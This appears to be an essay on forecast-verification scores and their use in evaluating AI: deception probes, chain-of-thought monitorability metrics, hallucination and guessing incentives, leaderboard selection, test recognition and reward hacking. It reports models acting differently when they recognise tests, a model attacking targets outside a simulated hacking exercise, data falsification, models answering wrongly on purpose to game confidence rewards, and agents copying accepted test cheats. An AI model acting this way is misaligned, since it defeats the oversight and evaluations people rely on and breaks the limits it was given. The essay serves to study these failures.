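In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that probes for detecting deception had a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method was to average the probe's readings over each reply and set the threshold from those averages, but the code set the threshold from the individual readings, pooled across all replies. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

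In this method, the 1% is the false-alarm rate on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies. The rate may be quite different on honest answers to suspicious questions, which a deception detector would face in practice.

Cooney and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over. They trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny them when asked. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary models that had only been told to lie. On the specially trained models, the median fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

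The probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer fell from 0.91 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. At least part of the collapse therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the cases. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

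Thresholds do sometimes carry over. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, where one was lying and the other was telling the truth. Using a threshold set on their own data, their best probe for this test caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. But if only 1 in 10,000 denials were a lie, the same rates would produce about 300 false alarms for every lie.

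OpenAI's tests on sensitive conversations show the same difficulty with a model's failure rate. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The reduction in errors didn't carry over exactly either:

| | Failures on the hard test, before and after the update | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
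|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Adjusting for the base rate would not turn the third column into the fourth, because the hard cases differ from ordinary ones in kind as well as in number. For two of the three topics, OpenAI built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. This probably exaggerated the improvement, since testing an old model on cases chosen because it failed them makes it look especially bad.

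### A product that rewards random flagging

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ways of measuring how well this works, which they call monitorability. In its simplest form, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, their score is

hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

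The second factor is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. Like the Peirce score, the product does not depend on the base rate, and it is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing.

However, the product is not equitable, because it gives credit for random flagging. For a monitor that flags a random fraction q of cases, both rates average q, so it scores q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin flip. The product can also rank random guessing above a monitor with some skill. A monitor that catches 20% of bad cases and flags 2% of harmless ones scores 0.196, less than the coin flip, although its Peirce score is 0.18 and the coin flip's is zero.

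The product exceeds the Peirce score by the false-alarm rate times the miss rate, so the flaw matters mainly for weak monitors. For the detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the difference is only 0.0005.

Guan and colleagues' score for experiments in which researchers change the model's input is more generous to guessers. In a typical experiment, the researchers add a cue that points to a particular answer, and the monitor must tell from the reasoning whether the cue influenced the model. Some models would have given the cued answer anyway, and nobody can tell which individual answers the cue caused. The score therefore uses the smallest share of cued answers that the cue must have caused:

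R = (rate of the cued answer with the cue − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cue.

It then takes the share of cued answers that were flagged, divides it by R, caps the result at 1, and uses that in place of the hit rate. The other factor is the geometric mean of two shares of correct negatives, one for runs without the cue and one for runs in which the model was shown the cue but gave a different answer.

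Suppose a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 25%, so that R is 0.2. A monitor that flags 20% of all runs at random scores 1 on the first factor and 0.8 on the second, for a total score of 0.8. In general, when R is at most one half, flagging at random at rate R scores 1 − R. This score rises as the cue gets weaker, so experiments with weak cues can make a useless monitor look excellent.

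Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, identify the source of the trouble. They prove that the first factor is only an upper limit on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor detects, because it assumes that as many flags as possible fell on those answers. The lower limit assumes the opposite:

(share of cued answers flagged + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if this is negative.

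For the random monitor above, the lower limit is zero. The choice of limit can also reverse a conclusion about a real model. After Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to explain its reasoning more openly, the model's score on one set of logic questions rose by 12.5 points with the upper limit and fell by 6.2 points with the lower one. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026.

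Random flagging may not have inflated many published results. *Value Leakage* (2026) broke the score into its parts for several models and found both shares of correct negatives at or near 1. They would be lower if the monitor often flagged at random. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) still uses the product. It applies the version with cues to cheating by models, and the simple version to whether a monitor can recognise a model trained with a faulty reward.

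Balanced accuracy is as easy to calculate as the simple product and, unlike the product, is equitable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses it for monitors that look for errors in reasoning. Cooney and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on the ratio of lies to honest answers in a test.

### Skill that comes from pooling

Scores that do not depend on the base rate still have another problem when evaluators combine groups with different base rates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasting the weather is impossible. The best anyone can do is draw a random forecast from each island's climate.

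Suppose the event is a warm day, which happens 90% of the time on one island and 10% of the time on the other. Forecasters on each island predict warm days at random, as often as they occur. Over 1,000 days on each island, the average counts are:

| | Warm island | Cool island | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Misses | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Correct negatives | 10 | 810 | 820 |
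| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Neither forecaster has any skill, but the pooled table appears to show a lot. The warm island supplies 90% of the events and gets most of the warnings, so the pooled score gives credit for knowing which island is warmer. Gilbert's corrected ratio is zero on each island but 0.47 for the pooled table.

Hamill and Juras found a similar gap in 25 winters of real rainfall forecasts for the United States. Gilbert's ratio was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but only about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often it rained heavily and averaged the groups' scores. Only part of the difference is imaginary skill. Forecasts scored better in wetter places, which supplied most of the hits and so dominated the pooled score.

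An AI test set can be balanced overall and still give a misleading score if the share of bad cases differs between its sources. Suppose an evaluator combines 1,000 long agent runs, 90% of them sabotage, with 1,000 short chats, 10% of them harmful. Exactly half of the combined cases are bad. A detector that flags every long transcript and no short one has a balanced accuracy of 90%, although it cannot distinguish good from bad within either set. To prevent this, the evaluator has to balance good and bad cases within each source.

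It is unclear how much pooling has inflated real AI results, but some researchers take precautions that would limit the inflation. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled their training data for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added text the model had not written, so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* typically averages scores over tasks and then over categories. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) averages over individual questions. A detector that recognised only the source of a case would gain nothing from that kind of averaging, as long as constant flagging scored zero.

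Tests of model judges may be more exposed to this problem. Collot and colleagues advise including responses from several models, so that the test captures any bias the judge has towards particular models. But if one model breaks the rules in 40% of its responses and another in 5%, a judge could get a good pooled score by recognising the first model's writing style, and would then be unreliable on any new model.

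Hamill and Juras mainly recommend scoring each group separately and averaging the results if a single number is necessary. This needs enough cases in every group, which is hard to arrange when events are rare. They also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a day warmer than the local median, but lies and sabotage have no obvious equivalent. Their last recommendation, which is easy to adopt, is to check that a forecast with no skill gets the result it should before trusting a score. For an AI benchmark, this would mean scoring a detector whose only input is which dataset or model each case came from.

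## Hedging: forecasts shaped to please the score

In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein wrote that people who issue probability forecasts should not hedge, meaning that they should state what they believe. They also wrote, in what seems to conflict with this, that a meteorologist working under a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to" hedge to get the best score. Jolliffe quotes both statements in *Playing the score*, a talk to forecasting specialists, and traces the second to a panel discussion from 1952.

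In everyday use, hedging means betting on both sides to limit losses. Murphy defined it for meteorology as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast they issue, so a hedged forecast can be bolder than what the forecaster believes. Jolliffe reconciles the two definitions by using only scores that hedging cannot improve. Such scores exist for probability forecasts, but for yes-or-no forecasts it is harder even to define an honest forecast.

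### Withdrawing half of Finley's warnings

Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and tornadoes occurred on 51 occasions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, worked out what would have happened if he had flipped a coin before issuing each warning and withdrawn about half of them:

| | Finley's record | After the coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 14 |
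| False alarms | 72 | 37 |
| Misses | 23 | 37 |
| Correct negatives | 2,680 | 2,715 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Threat score | 0.228 | 0.159 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0.261 |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0.261 |

The coin raises accuracy, even though it contains no information about tornadoes, because most of Finley's warnings were false alarms. Withdrawing a false alarm turns an error into a correct forecast, while withdrawing a hit does the opposite. According to Jolliffe, switching forecasts at random can't improve accuracy if hits outnumber false alarms and correct negatives outnumber misses. Finley's record doesn't meet the first condition, so withdrawing every warning would have raised his accuracy the most, to the ignoramus's 98.2%.

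The Peirce score falls because it is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and withdrawing a random half of the warnings halves both. Stephenson remarks that one could regard the coin flips as either a correction for issuing too many warnings or "a mild form of cheating".

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier published the best-known score for probability forecasts in 1950. The score for one forecast is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better.

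Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of hail is q but announces p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore proper, and misstating a belief worsens the expected score by the square of the misstatement.

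Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between p and x, the expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q). Someone who believes the chance of hail is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for announcing 0%. Under this linear score, forecasters do best by rounding every belief to 0 or 100%. The logarithmic score is proper, like Brier's. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

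Rescaling a proper score against a baseline can make it improper. The usual Brier skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by that of someone who always forecasts the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that this skill score is improper if the base rate comes from the sample being scored. The problem becomes smaller in large samples, and using a base rate from earlier data avoids it. In 1889, Clayton recommended using earlier data for a different reason.

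### Small probabilities and AI catastrophe

The Brier score gives forecasters very little reason to be careful with small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, forecasting 0.1% understates the risk tenfold but raises the expected penalty by only 0.009², or 0.000081. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0099, so the increase is less than 1%. Forecasting 50.9% when one believes 50% raises the expected penalty by the same amount. In a forecasting tournament that averages Brier scores over many questions, effort spent on rare disasters would hardly affect anyone's rank.

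The logarithmic score penalizes understating a rare risk more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% but says 0.1% raises their expected score from 0.056 to 0.070, where lower is better. The penalty is about the same as for saying 58% when one believes 50%. But chance still dominates small samples. The honest forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,000 independent cases with the Brier score, or about 1,100 with the logarithmic score.

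Forecasters may have an incentive to understate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. If there is no catastrophe, a person who said 0.1% will outscore a person who said 1% on either score, even if 1% was the better estimate. Forecasters may also reasonably doubt that anyone will calculate the scores after a catastrophe. If so, the only Brier score they expect to receive for a forecast of p is p², the score when no catastrophe occurs, and their best forecast is zero whatever they believe. The proof that the Brier score is proper averages over both outcomes, so it doesn't apply when only one of them will be scored.

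A good score on such a question is therefore almost no evidence of good judgement about catastrophe. Scoring the same people on more frequent events, such as smaller AI incidents, would give better evidence if skill at forecasting small incidents carries over to large ones.

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) finds that proper scores can penalise errors in opposite directions unequally, and that this makes hedging possible when the distribution of outcomes shifts. Under the logarithmic score, for example, if the true probability is 1%, forecasting 0.1% adds about five times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 1.9%.

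### Each yes-or-no score has its own threshold

A forecaster who must say yes or no has to choose how likely an event must be before warning of it, and the score determines the best threshold.

For the Peirce score, suppose there will be E events and N non-events, and the forecaster is considering one more warning, for a case with probability q. On average the warning adds q hits and 1 − q false alarms, so it changes the score by

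q/E − (1 − q)/N.

This is positive when q/(1 − q) exceeds E/N, the odds of the event at its base rate, so the forecaster should warn whenever q is above the base rate.

Similar reasoning gives the other thresholds:

- **Accuracy.** A warning gains a correct forecast if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, so the threshold is 50%.
- **F1.** The score is twice the hits divided by the number of warnings plus the number of events. An extra warning adds 2q to the top and 1 to the bottom, which helps only if q is more than half the current F1. The threshold is therefore half the best F1 the forecaster can attain. It is the same for the threat score, which ranks forecasters in the same order.
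- **Extreme dependency score.** This score, which meteorologists designed for very rare events, uses the numbers of hits, misses and cases but ignores how many warnings were false. The threshold is zero.

The Heidke score's threshold lies between the base rate and 50%, and rises with the forecaster's skill.

To see the thresholds at work, imagine a hail forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. Out of 1,000 days, 5 have an 80% chance of hail, 20 have a 30% chance, 175 have a 4% chance and 800 have a chance of about 0.4%. Hail falls on 20 days in all. The forecaster can set the bar for a warning in four places, and the best score in each column is in bold:

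| Warn if the chance is at least | Warnings | Hits | Accuracy | F1 | Peirce score | Extreme dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | **98.3%** | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 25 | 10 | 97.5% | **0.44** | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 4% | 200 | 17 | 81.4% | 0.15 | **0.66** | 0.92 |
| 0.4% (every day) | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0 | **1.00** |

The forecaster has the same knowledge in every row, but each of the four scores is best in a different row. To get the best Peirce score, the forecaster should issue 200 warnings, 183 of which they expect to be wrong. AI researchers who tune a detector for balanced accuracy set its threshold in the same way. The detector should flag any case whose evidence is even slightly more typical of bad cases than of harmless ones.

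Jolliffe conjectured in his talk that equitable scores make hedging impossible for yes-or-no forecasts. He noted that switching forecasts at random always lowers the Peirce score of a forecaster with some skill, but asked whether forecasters might depart from their beliefs in other ways. The 4% row appears to show one such way, if a forecast of hail is supposed to mean that hail is likely.

Whether a forecast counts as hedging depends on what the forecaster believed. Jolliffe pointed out that forecasters' real beliefs are probabilities, so a flat "hail" or "no hail" always differs from what they think. In that sense every yes-or-no forecast is a hedge. In 1985, Murphy and a colleague, Harald Daan, proposed a weaker requirement called consistency. Forecasters get a rule for turning their probabilities into forecasts, such as "warn if the chance is above 10%", and a score is consistent with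 the rule if following the rule gives the best expected score. Jolliffe wondered whether it would be more natural to start from the score and ask which rule fits it. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) concedes that nobody fully understands consistency, equitability or propriety.

Forecasters need to know the probability threshold for a "yes" before they forecast. If a weather service asks for "yes or no" and only later announces that it is using the Peirce score, the results depend on how well its forecasters guessed the scoring rule as well as how well they understood the weather.

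### Why no score is both proper and equitable

Asking for probabilities removes the need for a threshold, but Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score for probability forecasts can be both proper and equitable. They used calculus, though the core of the proof is short.

Let a score give S₁(p) when the event happens and S₀(p) when it doesn't. If the base rate is θ, someone who always forecasts p will on average score

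θS₁(p) + (1 − θ)S₀(p).

Always forecasting the same probability p takes no skill, so an equitable score must give constant forecasts the same average score for every p. If the event happens with frequency θ, that average is also the expected score of a forecaster who believes the chance is θ and announces p. A score that always favours honesty must make this expected score best at p = θ and worse everywhere else, so no score can both be equitable and always favour honesty.

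With a base rate of 2%, always forecasting 2% gives an average Brier score of 0.0196 and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, though neither forecaster knows anything about individual days. The linear score is equitable only when the base rate is exactly 50%, and it is never proper.

The proof covers scores that average a separate mark for each forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the result holds more widely. They would keep propriety and regard equitability as largely irrelevant to probability forecasts. Without equitability, skill has no single zero point, so a system can have negative skill compared with a constant forecast but positive skill compared with random probabilities. They suggest testing for skill by requiring a better score than the best unskilled forecast.

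### Language models that guess

Like yes-or-no forecasters, language models often turn an uncertain belief into a flat statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain such errors in two steps. Models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, and training scores their predictions with the logarithmic score, a proper score that tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. But a calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability over the whole year, and it has to pick one date when it writes an answer. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the rate of such errors after this stage will be roughly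 at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training is supposed to correct this, and the second step explains why it has not done so fully. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average, so the threshold for answering is zero, as it is for issuing a warning under the extreme dependency score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up favouring models that guess, because they choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores.

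"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but apparently less than it would give an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

A revised version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

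| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini initially had lower accuracy than o4-mini. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. It then got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% wrong. Its accuracy had risen by 6 percentage points and its error rate by about 56. So o4-mini's original lead seems to have come from guessing more.

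### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know". A model should then answer only if

q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, as in India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

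Error penalties already existed in AI too, but Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors, because few people look at specialised tests of hallucination, and they want each question to state its penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Stating the penalty serves the same purpose as Murphy and Daan's rule for forecasters. If the penalty is hidden, a model with the right level of caution for one penalty will be too cautious or too bold for another. Stating it makes a single strategy best for every penalty, because the model can adjust its caution to each one.

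Open rubrics are also closely related to the Brier score. In an equivalent version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t, where t is the threshold. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability q of being right but the model behaves as if the probability were p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its expected score is

½ + ½q² − ½(p − q)².

The last term is half the Brier penalty for misstating q. Testing a model at many thresholds therefore measures roughly what the Brier score does, without asking the model for a probability.

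To see how penalties would affect developers' choices, the researchers gave four models a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, compares its answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. These are the average scores on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard:

| | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
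| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who scored with the penalty would adopt it. The penalty has this effect even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the penalty mainly helps the models without the safeguard, which gain between 0.03 and 0.20. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

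### Objections and adoption

The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, so the choice of penalty is open to the same objection as the Peirce score's weighting of misses. Kalai and colleagues note that a mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about an acronym. They avoid choosing a single penalty by stating a range, but they acknowledge that real users rarely specify one, so ordinary prompts are closer to normal use. Their three categories also don't account for answers such as "I would guess" or distinguish more serious errors from less serious ones.

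It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but don't separate the two empirically. The SimpleQA results show that models respond to a stated penalty, but not that benchmark grading taught them to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that training on human ratings also encourages guessing, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference.

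*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training a model with one fixed penalty gives it one fixed attitude to risk, regardless of what a user needs. Wu and colleagues had earlier put the confidence target in the prompt, but their model did not learn to behave differently for different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a training method meant to fix this.

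None of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 review subtracted points for wrong answers. Anthropic has since adopted a penalty in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite. Its "net score" gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They consider this better than plain accuracy, though they don't think a confidence threshold of 50% suits every use. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, scores answers as right or wrong but also reports calibration error, the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could get a perfect calibration error of zero by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

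Models can learn to exploit a similar loophole when developers train them to state their confidence. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer expects a reward of 0.75 for giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence, it gets a reward of 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of behaviour in small versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. Under some rewards, the models declined to answer more often as their accuracy fell, and the paper concludes that they mostly did so as a way to be wrong. This generally happened less under rewards where a deliberate error never raises the expected reward.

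Adding a point for each correct answer is one way to build such a reward. The honest model's expected reward is then 1 + q², while the deliberately wrong model still gets only 1. Weather forecasters never needed this correction, because the proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecaster can't change q, and they can't change the chance of hail.

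## When the system under test can change what is counted

Forecasters can't change the weather, and much of forecast verification depends on this. Finley could have issued a thousand tornado warnings without adding to the 51 occasions on which tornadoes occurred. This is why the Peirce score can treat the number of events as fixed, and why meteorologists want scores that the base rate doesn't affect.

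A model tested for its own misbehaviour produces the events being counted. If it behaves differently because someone is counting, even an accurate count from the test may be wrong for ordinary use.

A model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only outside tests will produce the same counts in a test. Any score calculated from those counts will therefore be the same for both, even if the score is equitable or proper.

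The count can also mislead if developers choose which results to publish, or if AI agents exploit the grader and copy one another.

### Models that recognise tests

To find out whether models can recognise tests, researchers show them transcripts and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. The standard measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores among the nine models in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks.

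Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 746 transcripts and 12 models, many of them newer. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. But that assumes the models answer honestly, which neither their study nor earlier ones tested. If a model hid its ability to recognise tests, the upper limit would be too low.

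Recognition distorts a result only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let h be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and f the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Suppose it misbehaves at rate u when it takes a case for real use and at rate v when it takes it for a test. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

real rate − test rate = (h − f)(u − v).

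The first factor is the model's Peirce score as a detector of tests. Williams and colleagues collected the figures needed to estimate it for GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify real conversations and several kinds of test. They also had separate runs of GPT-5.2 check the written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it:

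| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting graders | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The figures in the first column give GPT-5.2 a Peirce score of about 0.95 for detecting tests. Suppose a model that detects tests this well misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. An evaluator would measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.1%, while users would experience a rate of 1.9%.

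Evaluators could correct for u − v if they knew it. They have evidence that it isn't always zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity associated with test recognition.

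It can even be unclear whether a test overstates or understates the danger. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking exercises with what looked like accidental internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded this, the test would overstate the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before going out of bounds.

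Other system cards from 2026 also report that models recognize tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its card for Mythos 5 reports significant rates of this awareness and says that the model, like Opus 4.8 before it, does not always put it into words.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because of its awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing.

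One partial remedy is to drop the runs in which a model mentions being tested, as OpenAI did with its replayed coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on all the tasks, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. So expressed awareness doesn't explain why Astra had fewer flags, but unexpressed awareness still could.

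### Entries that never reach the leaderboard

A developer can influence a test's result even if the model doesn't recognise the test. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, users write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

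Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best score benefits from noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

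The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report the results of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which falls towards zero as new votes come in. New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, because the developer chose the version before anyone cast them.

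New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the model that Arena users like best. But the chosen version may suit Arena's voters without being better in general, which matters if readers take the score as a general measure of quality.

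Neither equitable nor proper scores prevent this kind of selection. Suppose 27 people each flipped a coin every day for 1,000 days to decide whether to warn of hail, and hail fell on 20 of those days. Their average Peirce score would be close to zero, as expected of an equitable score, but the best of them would score about 0.2.

Proper scores can stop rewarding honesty when forecasters choose which of their forecasts are counted. Someone who believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 50% expects a Brier score of 0.25 if they forecast 50%. If they could privately record one forecast of 0% and another of 100%, then publish the better one after seeing the weather, they would be certain of a perfect score of 0.

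The same selection could make a safety result look better than it is. Suppose a company audits ten equally safe versions of a model, each averaging ten flags per audit. The version with the fewest flags would have about 5.5 on average. If the company released that version and published its audit, the model would look almost twice as safe as it was. Auditing the chosen version again on new cases would remove the bias.

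Both sides propose changing the procedure but not the formula. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every result permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

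### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Recording a result can also change later behaviour when agents see one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular ones, and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

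In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The share that cheated depended heavily on what they saw:

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
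| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These results come from different experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little. Adding one accepted cheat to the record greatly increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, for example from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

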